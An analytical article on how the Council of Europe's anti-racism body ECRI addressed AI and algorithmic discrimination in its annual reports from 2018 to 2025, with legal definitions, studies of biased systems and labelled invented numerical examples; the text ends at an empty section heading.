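# Artificial intelligence and algorithmic discrimination in ECRI's annual reports

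## What is ECRI, and what are its annual reports for?

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI) is an expert body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. Each year ECRI publishes a report that opens with the main trends it has observed in racism and intolerance in Europe. The report covering 2018 first included artificial intelligence (AI) among these trends, as a possible source of discrimination. AI no longer had its own heading after the report covering 2019. It later reappeared as a risk in policing and, in the report covering 2025, mainly as a tool against online hate speech.

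How much weight such passages can bear depends on who writes them, and from what material.

### Mandate and members

The heads of state and government of the Council of Europe's members decided to create ECRI at their first summit, in Vienna, on 9 October 1993, and it began work in 1994. Despite its name, it is not part of the European Commission in Brussels. The European Union (EU) is separate from the Council of Europe and has fewer members, and its representative in ECRI has no vote. On 13 June 2002 the Committee of Ministers, where member governments take the Council of Europe's decisions, gave ECRI its own statute in the Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)8* (2002). The founders did not set ECRI up to monitor a specific treaty, as europewatchdog.info's *Commission against Racism (ECRI)* points out. ECRI therefore has no treaty of its own that it could declare a state to have breached,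 although under its statute it must work in the light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the related case law.

Each government appoints one member for a five-year term, renewable twice. Members must have recognised expertise in dealing with racism and intolerance. They serve in a personal capacity, and the statute forbids them to take instructions from their government. A government can replace a member mid-term only if the member resigns, can no longer do the job or no longer meets the conditions of independence and expertise. If the Committee of Ministers thinks an appointee doesn't meet those conditions, it asks the government to choose someone else. These rules protect members' independence, although governments still choose the members and review each other's choices.

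ECRI's *Monitoring racism and intolerance* lists the grounds that ECRI currently covers: "race", skin colour, citizenship, national or ethnic origin, language, religion, sex characteristics, gender identity and sexual orientation. ECRI puts "race" in quotation marks because it rejects the theory that different human races exist. The list does not include age, disability or discrimination against women as such. ECRI looks at these mainly where they combine with a listed ground, as in the case of Roma women. Much of what people discuss as AI bias, such as recruitment software that marks down women, is therefore at the edge of ECRI's mandate or outside it.

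ECRI also does not take individual complaints, which go to the European Court of Human Rights. Someone who believes a bank's software refused them a loan because of their origin cannot bring the case to ECRI. Non-governmental organisations can raise questions with it directly, but it deals with structural or general problems.

### Country monitoring and the force of a recommendation

ECRI has three lines of work under its statute: it monitors countries one by one, works on general themes, and maintains relations with civil society. The third now includes its dealings with equality bodies, which are national public institutions that promote equality and help victims of discrimination.

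Country monitoring supplies most of the material for the annual reports. ECRI covers all member states in cycles of about five years. For each country, it notifies the government and does desk research before a delegation visits. The delegation meets officials, equality bodies, civil society groups and independent experts, and goes to places where the groups concerned live. Much of what it hears and reads is confidential. ECRI then sends the government a draft for a confidential dialogue to remove factual errors, and adopts the final text. The government may append its own viewpoint and, under the statute, may prevent publication by expressly opposing it.

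A country report contains up to 15 recommendations, and ECRI marks two of them as priorities. Eighteen months after publication, it asks the government and independent partners what has been done about those two, then adopts conclusions based on their answers.

ECRI's reports do not bind states. Its statute describes the proposals in country reports as "suggestions and proposals" and provides no penalty for a government that ignores them. ECRI cannot order a ministry to stop using a piece of software, and it cannot award compensation to anyone the software has harmed.

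The same is true of its General Policy Recommendations, the main product of its thematic work. Each is a standing text addressed to all member governments on a single subject, such as policing, employment or hate speech. ECRI describes them as guidelines that policy-makers "are invited to use" when they draw up national strategies. None of the 17 is devoted to AI, so when ECRI comments on AI in an annual report, it is extending standards that it wrote with human decision-makers in mind.

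A recommendation can still have effects, some of them through other institutions. The 2018 report (ECRI, 2019) lists five judgments from that year in which the European Court of Human Rights cited ECRI's work. The EU went further in May 2024, when it adopted a directive with binding standards for equality bodies. The 2024 report (ECRI, 2025) says these standards explicitly build on ECRI's General Policy Recommendation No. 2. In that case a guideline became law, but only because a body with legislative power took it up, and only for EU member states.

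ECRI began preparing the first reports of its fifth monitoring cycle in 2013 and finished the last follow-up in 2022. ECRI (2023) counted 940 recommendations in 47 country reports, 94 of them with priority. Governments had fully or partly implemented 62% of the priority recommendations, a respectable result for a body that cannot impose sanctions. However, ECRI did the grading itself, counted partial implementation towards the 62%, and did not follow up on the other 846 recommendations. In the Council of Europe's *Interview with Bertil Cottier, Chair of ECRI*, on the 2025 report, Cottier, the Swiss member, said that states have more data and tools than ten years ago and that "what is often missing is actual implementation". He does not think a shortage of standards is the main problem.

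### How an annual report is built

ECRI's statute requires only an annual activity report, which goes to the Committee of Ministers and the public. ECRI adds a chapter on main trends at the front. Each report appears the year after the one it covers, so the 2018 report came out in June 2019 and the 2025 report on 28 May 2026. ECRI's chair then discusses the report with the Committee of Ministers.

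ECRI gives its own assessment in the main trends chapter, which is short. The chapter has 30 numbered paragraphs in the 2018 report, 33 in the 2024 report and 16 in the 2025 report, and a topic may get a single paragraph. The activities chapter that follows records the year's visits, country reports, seminars, conferences and elections to internal posts.

This division matters for anyone looking up a topic. In the 2025 report, for instance, ECRI (2026) mentions AI in both chapters. In the trends chapter, ECRI makes its own observation about AI tools against online hate. The activities chapter describes a seminar at which staff of equality bodies and others discussed biased algorithms in policing and immigration control. This account shows that ECRI considered the subject worth debating, but it does not make the speakers' views ECRI's findings.

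ECRI has changed how it describes the basis of its trends. In the 2018 report, it wrote that it had observed them during its various activities and that, although they differ from country to country, they are "sufficiently widespread to justify a special mention". ECRI (2020) repeated this wording in the 2019 report. By the 2022 report, ECRI had replaced it with a statement that its conclusions "rely predominantly on findings stemming from its country monitoring visits". The 2024 and 2025 reports contain nearly the same sentence. The two reports that gave AI its own heading do not contain it, so we cannot assume that ECRI based what it wrote about AI in them on country visits.

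Even where visits are the basis, they cover only some of the 46 member states each year. ECRI made eight visits in 2022, twelve in 2024 and nine in 2025. It also chooses the themes of its visits in advance. The sixth cycle, which started in 2019, dealt with equality and access to rights, hate speech and hate-motivated violence, and integration. The seventh, which started in 2025, deals with hate speech and hate crime and with equal treatment in education and healthcare. AI is not a core theme of either cycle. A delegation may come across it within one of these themes or raise it as a country-specific topic, but ECRI is not obliged to ask every government about it. The choice of themes also seems to shape the trends, since the 2025 report, the first of the new cycle, is devoted to hate speech alone.

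### Why a trend is a judgement

The main trends in ECRI's annual reports are not statistics, because they have no definition of what is counted, no population and no method of counting that stays the same from year to year. ECRI sets no threshold for "widespread", usually writes "several" or "a number of" member states without naming them, and draws partly on confidential evidence that readers cannot check. Any figures come from other sources, such as surveys or official hate crime data.

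The 2024 report's section on racial profiling shows why ECRI works in this way. Racial profiling is the use by police of grounds such as skin colour or religion, without objective justification, to decide whom to stop or investigate. People who distrust the police rarely file complaints with them. As ECRI explains, official complaint figures therefore cannot show accurately how common profiling is, and in some places may not show it at all. ECRI relied instead on reports by civil society organisations, surveys of the communities affected, court judgments and, in a few instances, the accounts of serving or former officers. Experts who weigh such material together can notice a problem that does not appear in the official figures, but they cannot say how large it is or how much it has grown since the year before.

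If a topic appears among the main trends, that is therefore evidence that ECRI's members thought it important that year. If it is missing the next year, they may still think it important but have visited different countries, or given the space to a war or a wave of antisemitic violence. The disappearance of the AI heading after 2019 is thus only weak evidence that they had lost interest in AI.

### Discrimination by people and by software

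ECRI takes its legal vocabulary from General Policy Recommendation No. 7, on national legislation against racism, which it adopted in 2002 and amended in 2017. In the amended text, ECRI (2018) defines racism as the belief that a ground such as race, religion or ethnic origin justifies contempt for people or a notion of superiority. Racial discrimination concerns how people are treated, so it is the more useful concept for software.

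Direct racial discrimination means treating people differently on such a ground without an objective and reasonable justification. A justification counts only if the treatment pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. For example, a swimming pool manager who turns away Roma children but admits other children discriminates directly, unless the manager has a justification, such as the Roma children not following a rule on bathing hats.

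Indirect racial discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral factor", as ECRI calls it (a provision, criterion or practice), puts members of a group at a disadvantage, again without such a justification. For example, an employer who requires a native speaker's command of the language for warehouse work shuts out many immigrants without naming any ethnic group.

Neither definition mentions intention. Under the explanatory notes, a prohibited ground need only be one factor among several, and a wrongly presumed ground is enough, as when someone suffers because an official mistakes them for a Muslim. ECRI also recommends that national law share the burden of proof, so that once a complainant has established facts that point to discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. ECRI first wrote these rules long before its reports discussed AI, but they suit it rather well. A program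 may combine hundreds of factors, nobody may have meant it to disadvantage anyone, and the person affected can seldom see how it works.

In the 2018 and 2019 reports, ECRI's footnote on discrimination defines only direct discrimination, although the cases ECRI saw multiplying in AI were indirect and unintended.

Automated decision-making means that software makes or prepares a decision about a person, as when a program scores a loan application and a bank clerk follows the score. The software may apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as a minimum income. It may also use machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from many past examples, called training data. If a developer trains a face recognition system mostly on photographs of white people, the system is likely to make more mistakes with Black people. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the design, data or use of such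 software leads to unjustified worse treatment of a protected group.

A proxy is a neutral-looking feature that correlates with a protected one. The usual example is a postcode in a city where ethnic groups live apart, as Roma do in many places. Suppose a lender's software rejects every applicant from a district where 60% of Roma applicants and 5% of other applicants live. It then rejects those shares of each group on this criterion alone, even though the lender's files don't record ethnic origin. Under Recommendation No. 7, the postcode is an apparently neutral factor, and whether its use is discriminatory depends on whether the lender can justify it. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but a blanket refusal by district is hard to defend as proportionate if the lender could check each applicant's income instead.

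Deleting ethnic origin from the files does not solve this problem and makes it harder to find. To work out the two percentages, somebody has to know which applicants are Roma, and a lender or public authority that records no ethnic data cannot tell from its files.

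## What did the 2018 and 2019 reports say about AI, and on what evidence?

ECRI wrote one paragraph on AI in its 2018 report, mostly describing a debate. In the two paragraphs on AI in its 2019 report, it stated which kind of AI discrimination was common and what caused it. Those claims need much more evidence than a description of a debate.

### The two passages

In the 2018 report, ECRI noted "an unfolding discussion at many levels" about possible links between AI and racial discrimination. It accepted that AI can benefit people, but was concerned that AI could also "embed and perpetuate bias and discrimination, whether intentionally or unintentionally". ECRI expected this concern to grow as the use of AI increased. It also wrote that those who manage AI tools may overlook the public interest or cultural, social, language or gender-based contexts. As evidence, it mentioned "some research",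 without naming any, which suggested that profiling and advertising systems had facilitated discrimination along racial and religious lines.

In the 2019 report, ECRI wrote that cases of deliberate discrimination through AI appeared "so far" to be rare, while examples of "unintended and/or indirect discrimination" were multiplying. It named four usual causes of the latter: unrecognised bias among the designers of AI systems, a lack of transparency, biased and limited training data, and a lack of mechanisms to detect and prevent discrimination. It also called for more awareness among AI companies, governments, civil society, and equality and data protection bodies.

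The 2019 passage thus adds a judgement about frequency and an explanation. It leaves out the points about advertising and about language and culture.

### Where the wording came from

Much of this probably comes from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study that Dutch law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote for the Council of Europe's anti-discrimination department. The study examines where AI discriminates, which laws protect people, and what ECRI, national equality bodies and others should do about it. The opinions in it are his own. The Council of Europe published it in February 2019, four months before the 2018 report came out, and he discussed it with ECRI at its plenary meeting in Strasbourg in June 2019.

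ECRI's 2018 report does not cite the Council of Europe study *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2019), but its wording is very close to the study's announcement. Both texts mention AI's impact on "our personal lives", its opportunities "for the benefit of people" and its potential to "embed and perpetuate bias and discrimination". ECRI's version is more cautious. In the announcement, AI "has a huge impact", whereas ECRI wrote that it "can have an enormous impact". The announcement calls bias "one of the most pressing challenges" of AI, while ECRI called it "a challenge and a concern". Only ECRI's text includes the phrase "whether intentionally or unintentionally".

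ECRI may have copied the announcement, or both texts may come from the same draft. The announcement gives ECRI's web address, and ECRI had met the Council of Europe's director of anti-discrimination in December 2018 to discuss his directorate's work. At least part of the "unfolding discussion" that ECRI observed was therefore probably taking place within the Council of Europe, its own organisation.

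The unnamed research on advertising may also come from the study. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, found that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinities". Spanish researchers found that Facebook had labelled 73% of its EU users with sensitive interests, including "Islam", that advertisers could use to choose their audience. He also gives an example of neglected language context. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and when Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences into English, it used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse.

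### The four causes

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes six ways in which AI can lead to discrimination. Five are unintentional, and he takes them from the US scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst: how an organisation defines what the system should predict, how people label the training examples, how they collect them, which features they select, and whether those features act as proxies for a protected group. The sixth is deliberate misuse. ECRI's four causes only partly match this list, because two of them explain why discrimination goes unnoticed rather than how it begins.

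**Unrecognised bias among designers.** Someone has to define a good employee for a recruitment system, for example as one who sells the most or one who is never late. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further from work, a system that selects for punctuality puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job better in other respects. US employers who favour graduates of famous and expensive universities can likewise disadvantage racial groups that rarely attend them. "Bias" is perhaps too narrow a word for this, since an unprejudiced designer could make the same choices. However, Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that AI developers, who are often mostly white and male, might pay more attention to discrimination if their teams were more diverse.

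A lack of transparency allows unequal treatment to continue, though it does not itself create it. When a bank's website rejects a loan application, the customer does not see why, or how other applicants fared. Even researchers may be unable to find the cause of a difference in treatment. Datta, Tschantz and Datta simulated internet users who differed only in the gender they declared, and found that Google showed the "men" more advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. They could not determine whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or the behaviour of other users had caused the difference.

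**Biased and limited training data.** ECRI explains in brackets that training data do not include enough members of minority groups. This may be why some image software works badly for them. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs that classify faces by gender had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But more data on minorities would not have prevented discrimination by a program that a British medical school used to sort applications in the 1980s. The program learned from the school's earlier admission decisions, which had disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, and reproduced that disadvantage.

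Police records can even over-represent a minority if officers have stopped its members more often than other people. Software trained on such records sends more officers to the neighbourhoods where that minority lives. The officers then record more crime there, which seems to confirm the software's prediction. ECRI's explanation in brackets covers neither of these cases.

Organisations may discriminate without noticing because they have no mechanism to detect it. Princeton Review, a US company, sold the same online tutoring for between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars, depending on where the customer lived. ProPublica found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered a higher price, regardless of income. The company probably did not intend this, and could have detected it by comparing its prices with census data. As Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, academics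 and journalists discovered many of the known cases, which suggests that the organisations concerned often did not look.

### An invented example

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs in a warehouse, 800 from the majority population and 200 from an ethnic minority. The company's screening software has no data on ethnic origin. It was trained on staff records in which 40% of workers who commute for more than 45 minutes are often late, compared with 10% of the others. These rates are the same for majority and minority workers. The software therefore rejects everyone with a long commute, including 25% of the majority applicants and 60% of the minority applicants, most of whom live on the edge of the city.

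| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Rejected because of a long commute | 200 (25%) | 120 (60%) |
| Applicants who would be punctual | 660 | 144 |
| Punctual applicants rejected | 120 (18%) | 72 (50%) |

The software rejects minority applicants 2.4 times as often as majority applicants. Among applicants who would have been punctual, it rejects half of the minority group but fewer than one in five of the majority. The problem comes from using punctuality as the test and commuting time as the feature, not from the training data. The staff records are accurate, and the link between commuting and lateness is equally strong in both groups. Nobody notices the problem because the company does not compare the groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions a real US firm that leaves distance to work out of its scores for job applicants because it correlates with race.

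The best-known dispute about algorithmic discrimination, over a program called COMPAS, involves similar arithmetic. Some US courts use COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, denied that it was unfair, and the two sides mainly disagreed about which standard of fairness to apply. A risk score should mean the same for every group, so that 80% of defendants given an 80% risk reoffend, whatever their skin colour. But statisticians have shown that if the groups reoffend at different rates, such a score cannot also have the same error rates for each group. Someone must therefore decide which inequality counts as discrimination before a mechanism can detect it. ECRI found such mechanisms lacking but did not address this decision.

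### Gaps in the law and the case for sector-specific rules

Much of this discrimination is already illegal, because both the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law prohibit indirect discrimination. But Zuiderveen Borgesius finds three weaknesses in non-discrimination law. First, claimants must show that a rule affects their group disproportionately, usually with statistics that a rejected applicant does not have. Second, the organisation can then argue that the rule is justified, under a test so open-ended that the outcome is hard to predict. Third, the law generally protects only listed characteristics. It does not apply, for example, if an online shop charges more to users of a certain web browser and browser choice does not correlate with a protected characteristic. The same goes for pricing that makes poor people pay more, because financial status is not usually a protected characteristic.

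Data protection law fills some of these gaps. Organisations must tell people how they use their data and must assess high-risk uses beforehand, and public authorities can inspect their systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also prohibits, with exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This rule does not apply if, for example, a bank employee genuinely considers the software's advice before refusing a loan. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, as revised in 2018, gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, even if the decision is not fully automated.

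Data protection law has other gaps. A statement such as "80% of the people in this postcode pay late" is not personal data, so the law does not cover the predictive model itself, only its use on an individual. The law also restricts the collection of the ethnic data needed to check for discrimination, and the authorities that enforce it have limited resources.

Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that new rules are probably necessary, but that they should be specific to each sector. A chess computer does not pose the same risks as predictive policing, and different values are at stake even among systems that make decisions about people. A customer pays too much when pricing software makes a mistake, whereas the police may arrest an innocent person when their software makes one. For each sector, he would ask what the existing rules are meant to protect, how organisations use or could use AI and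 with what risks, and whether AI undermines the purpose of those rules.

This is a good argument against treating all AI alike, but a less convincing one against any general law, because a general law can impose stricter duties on riskier uses. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, does roughly this. The Council of Europe also began work on a general legal framework for AI. ECRI took no position on the question in its 2018 and 2019 reports.

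### Can anyone know that deliberate cases are rare?

In the 2018 report, ECRI wrote that it had "frequently noticed" a problem with jobs for refugees during its country visits, but on AI it had observed only a discussion. In the 2019 report, it mentioned the exchange with an expert and its own conference. Neither report's passage on AI names a country or gives a case or a figure. In the 2020 report, ECRI wrote that its findings on trends ordinarily rest mainly on country visits, in which case the AI passages were exceptions.

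The study cannot make up for this. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls it a "quick scan" of the literature, and many of its best-documented cases come from the United States, which ECRI does not monitor. His closest statement to ECRI's "rare" is that accidental indirect discrimination "probably occurs more often than intentional discrimination". That could be true even if intentional discrimination were common, and he gives no figures for it. He calls for more research on how often algorithmic decisions lead to discrimination, and even on how widely organisations use them.

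He also explains that an organisation can discriminate deliberately by using a proxy, which is harder to detect than open discrimination. The US retailer Target, for example, reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant. Target used the prediction for marketing, but an employer could use a similar one to avoid hiring pregnant women. We would therefore expect to know of few deliberate cases even if they were common.

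ECRI's categories add to the problem, because discrimination can be both deliberate and indirect. For example, a lender might reject applicants from a postcode to keep out Roma. Outsiders see only the postcode rule and may well think the effect is accidental. The word "multiply" is almost as hard to interpret, since the number of known examples also grows when more researchers look for them.

Some of the evidence in the study instead suggests deliberate discrimination. ProPublica found that some firms used Facebook to show job advertisements only to people under a certain age. However, age is outside ECRI's mandate, and although ProPublica showed that Facebook allowed advertisers to target people by ethnicity, it did not show how often they did so.

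ECRI's wording is a reasonable summary of the cases found by 2019, but it is not an estimate of how much deliberate discrimination there was. ECRI wrote "it appears so far", and in many of the study's examples the organisations had not set out to discriminate. A company that wants to exclude a minority also has simpler means than training a machine learning system. The legal definitions don't require intent, so a mistake about the share of deliberate cases would not change what organisations have to do. The wording is also a useful warning to well-meaning organisations, which might otherwise assume that they have nothing to check.

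### The Roadmap and the press

ECRI celebrated its 25th anniversary with a conference in Paris on 26 and 27 September 2019. Jean-Paul Lehners, then ECRI's chair, warned in the proceedings, *On the Road to Effective Equality* (2019), that AI would bring "tremendous benefits but also risks, such as unintended discrimination". One of the four sessions was on new technologies and the internet, with panellists from governments, regulators, a free-speech organisation and one AI company. The proceedings refer readers to a video for the discussion. In a short summary of it, the vice-chair Domenica Ghidei Biidu warned that a bias present when someone creates an algorithm can multiply fast. Her examples were well-paid jobs that Google advertised to men and self-driving cars that did not recognise a Black person as a human being.

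At the end of the conference, ECRI published its Roadmap to Effective Equality, which sets out its priorities for the following years. One of its 15 paragraphs is about technology. In it, ECRI acknowledged "the potential danger of racial profiling and discrimination" from new technologies such as AI and committed to raising awareness. It added that the same technologies could help to combat racism and promised to recommend ways of using them, but did not say which technologies it meant or when it would make these recommendations. The study gives one modest example of such a use, an AI system that could reveal gender stereotypes in a collection of stock photos.

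These promises concerned ECRI's own work. The part of the Roadmap addressed to governments did not mention AI. ECRI wrote in its 2019 report that the Roadmap had emphasised the need to raise awareness among AI companies, data protection bodies and others, but the Roadmap does not contain this list. Zuiderveen Borgesius had proposed considerably more than raising awareness, and the Roadmap includes little of the rest. He wanted equality bodies and monitoring bodies such as ECRI to bring in computer scientists and help to develop a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights. He also suggested that equality bodies could require public authorities to consult them before using AI to make decisions about people, and could take test cases to court.

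The 2019 report appeared on 27 February 2020. The last paragraph of the Council of Europe's press release, *Ultra-nationalism, antisemitism, anti-Muslim hatred*, repeated the AI passage almost word for word. The Brussels Times' *European Commission alarmed by growing racism in Europe* gave AI half a sentence, and its headline confused ECRI with the European Commission. Leblanc's *Commission against Racism is alarmed at situation in Europe*, written for the news agency Agence Europe, covered the passage in more detail but left out "it appears", and so stated as fact that deliberate cases "are rare". Leblanc also quoted ECRI's new chair, Maria Daniella Marouda, who expected the issue to become increasingly important and referred to the risks of facial recognition, which neither of ECRI's AI passages had mentioned.

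## What became of algorithmic discrimination in the reports after 2019?

After the 2019 report, ECRI never again treated AI as a separate main trend. AI still had a sub-heading in the 2020 report, then almost disappeared for three years, and returned in the 2024 report in a paragraph on police use of facial recognition.

| Report | Published | Main trends | AI and automated systems in the main trends chapter |
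|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June 2019 | About a dozen | Own heading, one paragraph |
| 2019 | 27 February 2020 | About a dozen | Own heading, two paragraphs |
| 2020 | 18 March 2021 | 4 | Sub-heading within the Covid-19 trend, three paragraphs |
| 2021 | June 2022 | 3 | AI not mentioned; one sentence on digital services and apps, one on police technology |
| 2022 | 1 June 2023 | 4 | None |
| 2023 | 20 June 2024 | 3 | None |
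| 2024 | 28 May 2025 | 4 | One paragraph on facial recognition in policing; a mention of AI in the section on equality bodies |
| 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 1 | One paragraph on AI tools against online hate |

### Software in the pandemic

ECRI (2021) wrote more about AI in its 2020 report than in either of the two earlier ones. Several governments had introduced contact-tracing apps, which record who has been near an infected person, and systems that predicted where infections would rise. Some authorities also used drones and QR codes to enforce quarantine. ECRI concluded that these tools had "not fairly represented communities", particularly minority groups living in poverty, and that misdirected public health measures had discriminated against such groups.

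In its example, a system used during a lockdown may treat a journey as a sign that someone is breaking the rules. But a hospital cleaner cannot work from home, and an asylum seeker may have to cross the city to reach a shelter or a food bank. Suppose 40% of adults in one district have to go out to work, compared with 10% in another. The first district will seem to have more rule-breakers even if everyone in both follows the rules, and if the police then patrol it more strictly, its residents will pay more fines. Movement works here like the postcode in the lending example.

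This explanation is plausible, but ECRI gave little evidence for it. It named no country, system or study, and its only footnote to the passage cites two European Commission documents about safeguards for apps. Elsewhere in the chapter, it mentioned studies showing that police in some countries had concentrated lockdown checks on suburban estates where most residents had a migrant background, but police could have done this without software. To find out whether software contributed, someone would have to compare police checks in similar districts with and without it. ECRI could not easily investigate, because it made only one country visit in 2020, to Norway, and relied more than usual on desk research and online meetings.

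Some of these tools are also only loosely described as artificial intelligence. A QR code is not AI, and a contact-tracing app may only log which phones were close to each other. ECRI's main concern with the apps was privacy. If a government stores the data on a central server, someone may be able to identify the users, and ECRI feared that disclosure could expose LGBTI people or ethnic and religious minorities to attacks and online hatred. Most apps reportedly avoided this by keeping the data on users' own phones, but this also makes it harder to discover whether an app works less well for some groups.

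The new sub-heading attracted little notice. The Council of Europe (2021) listed the four main trends when it announced the report, and AI was not among them.

### Three years with almost nothing

In the 2021 report, ECRI no longer used the term AI in its main trends. It noted that schools, health services and the authorities that issue residence and work permits had moved services online during the pandemic, and that some vulnerable groups could not benefit equally. Some children lacked a computer, a stable internet connection or even a reliable electricity supply.

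This is a serious inequality, but it is not algorithmic discrimination. A migrant who cannot open an online form is excluded before any software assesses the application. A staffed office would solve that problem but would not help an applicant to whom a scoring system gives a lower score because of where they live.

The other relevant sentence in the 2021 report, which is closer to the subject, is in the section on racism in policing. ECRI wrote that some equality bodies had examined the risks of racial profiling through "new and developing technologies", but did not say which technologies or what the bodies had found. The sentence belongs to a list of encouraging measures, so it is evidence that some institutions were looking at the problem, but not of the problem's extent.

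ECRI did not mention AI in the main trends of its next two reports. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe expert report on consequences of war in Ukraine* lists the themes of the 2022 report as the war, discrimination against LGBTI people and against Roma and Travellers, hate speech, and support for civil society. ECRI came closest to the subject when it said that information had come to light in some countries about illegal police surveillance of Roma, but it did not say whether the police had used software to analyse what they collected. In the 2023 report, ECRI wrote about antisemitism, anti-Muslim racism and people displaced by war.

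### Lost interest or a new format?

AI lost its heading because ECRI changed the format of its reports. Up to the 2019 report, ECRI divided the main trends chapter into about a dozen short topics, and a subject with only a paragraph or two could have its own heading. From the 2020 report onwards, it chose only one to four topics. AI would have had to rank among the few most important subjects of the year to keep its heading.

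It does not explain why ECRI did not include a single sentence on AI. The chapter did not get shorter at first, with 30 numbered paragraphs in the 2018 report, 37 in 2020 and 32 in 2022. The 2022 chapter has a section on police treatment of Roma, where a remark on predictive policing would have fitted well. Space was tighter in the 2023 report, where the chapter had 19 paragraphs.

The activities chapters suggest that ECRI continued to follow the subject. Its representatives attended two meetings of a Council of Europe committee on AI each year from 2020 to 2022, and six in 2023, although AI was missing from that year's main trends. ECRI also took part in a conference on algorithms and bias held by the French equality body and data protection authority in May 2020, a United Nations event on discrimination by AI that November, and an academic conference on the risks of AI in Stockholm in November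 2022.

Attendance takes little effort, however, and the six meetings in 2023 mainly reflect how often the committee met. ECRI's thematic work is better evidence of its priorities, because each General Policy Recommendation takes a working group a year or more. Since 2020, ECRI has revised its recommendations on antisemitism and anti-Muslim racism and adopted a new one on LGBTI people. In 2025, it decided to update its recommendation on school education next. It has not started a recommendation on AI or revised Recommendation No. 11 on policing, adopted in 2007, though it still refers governments to the latter in its sections on police racism.

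ECRI therefore seems to have stayed interested in AI without making it a priority. Its method is consistent with this, since AI is not a core theme of the country visits and will usually get into the chapter only if several delegations happen to come across it. ECRI may also have been content to leave AI to the specialised committees, although it has not said so.

### The committees and the treaty

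The Committee of Ministers set up the first of these committees, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), in September 2019, the month of ECRI's anniversary conference. According to ECNL's *Responsible AI*, an account by a non-profit law organisation that took part, CAHAI had two years to identify possible ways to regulate AI and prepare a feasibility study. CAHAI published the study in December 2020, and ECRI attended its plenary meeting that month.

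A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 and negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Racism is only one of the treaty's concerns, since it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general. But unlike ECRI's recommendations, it binds the states that ratify it. The six meetings that ECRI attended in 2023 took place during these negotiations. ECRI's annual reports list the dates but not what its representatives asked for, so they don't show whether ECRI influenced the text.

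A third committee, the Expert Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Equality and Discrimination, is closer to ECRI's own field. ECRI took part in its first two meetings, in February and September 2024, and ECRI's first vice-chair attended the third in February 2025. Here too, ECRI recorded only its attendance, not what the committee was drafting or had agreed.

### Facial recognition in the 2024 report

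In the 2024 report, ECRI returned to AI in its section on racial profiling. It noted concerns that police forces were planning to use facial recognition widely, although the technology can be flawed or biased. Studies from some member states had suggested that it could misidentify people or wrongly mark them as suspects, and that this risk was significantly higher for groups who already face discrimination. ECRI called for adequate safeguards but did not specify any.

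This claim is more definite than anything in the 2018 passage because it concerns one technology, one kind of user and one kind of error. But ECRI did not name the research or say how much higher the risk was. Buolamwini and Gebru's results do not show whether the claim is true, because they measured how well programs guess gender. The police want to know whether a face belongs to someone on a list, and a program that is bad at guessing gender may be good at that. A proper test would run the police's software, with their settings, on people from each group who are not on the list, and count how often it wrongly reports a match.

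The settings matter because the software calculates how similar two faces are and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold, which the police can change. In an invented example, a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 80,000 belong to the majority population and 20,000 to a minority. Twenty of the passers-by are on the police watchlist. The error rates below are also invented.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
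|---|---|---|
| False alert rate, majority | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| False alert rate, minority | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| False alerts, majority | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts, minority | 100 | 10 |
| Wanted people found, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9% | 44% |

The minority makes up a fifth of the passers-by but, with the lower threshold, more than half of those the software wrongly flags. Because most people who walk past a camera are not wanted, even an error rate of 0.5% can produce ten false alerts for every correct one.

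The police could reduce the number of people stopped by mistake by choosing the higher threshold and having an officer compare the two faces before anyone is stopped. The higher threshold cuts false alerts from 180 to 18, although the system would miss four more wanted people, and a careful officer would dismiss many of the 18. These measures would do less to reduce discrimination, since a minority passer-by is still five times as likely as a majority passer-by to trigger a false alert. Human review does not change this ratio if officers dismiss the same share of false alerts in both groups, and it makes the ratio worse if they find minority faces harder to tell apart. With real software, the ratio may also rise or fall with the threshold, so a police force would need to measure it at the setting it uses.

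Even software that is equally accurate for everyone can put a minority at a disadvantage, depending on where the police use it. Suppose they move the camera to a district where 80,000 of the 100,000 passers-by belong to the minority, and the false alert rate is now 0.1% for both groups. The software would wrongly flag 80 minority passers-by and 20 others. This is realistic, because ECRI observed in the same section that new measures had led police to intensify stops and searches in specific neighbourhoods without concrete suspicion against the people concerned. Safeguards should therefore cover where cameras are placed and who is put on the watchlist, as well as error rates.

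ECRI praised projects in which police record every stop, including the reason and the person's citizenship or ethnicity. It said these projects had reportedly made police work more transparent and reduced the risk of profiling. Police could keep the same kind of record of facial recognition alerts and note which ones proved wrong, but ECRI did not suggest this safeguard.

### Equality bodies and the October 2025 seminar

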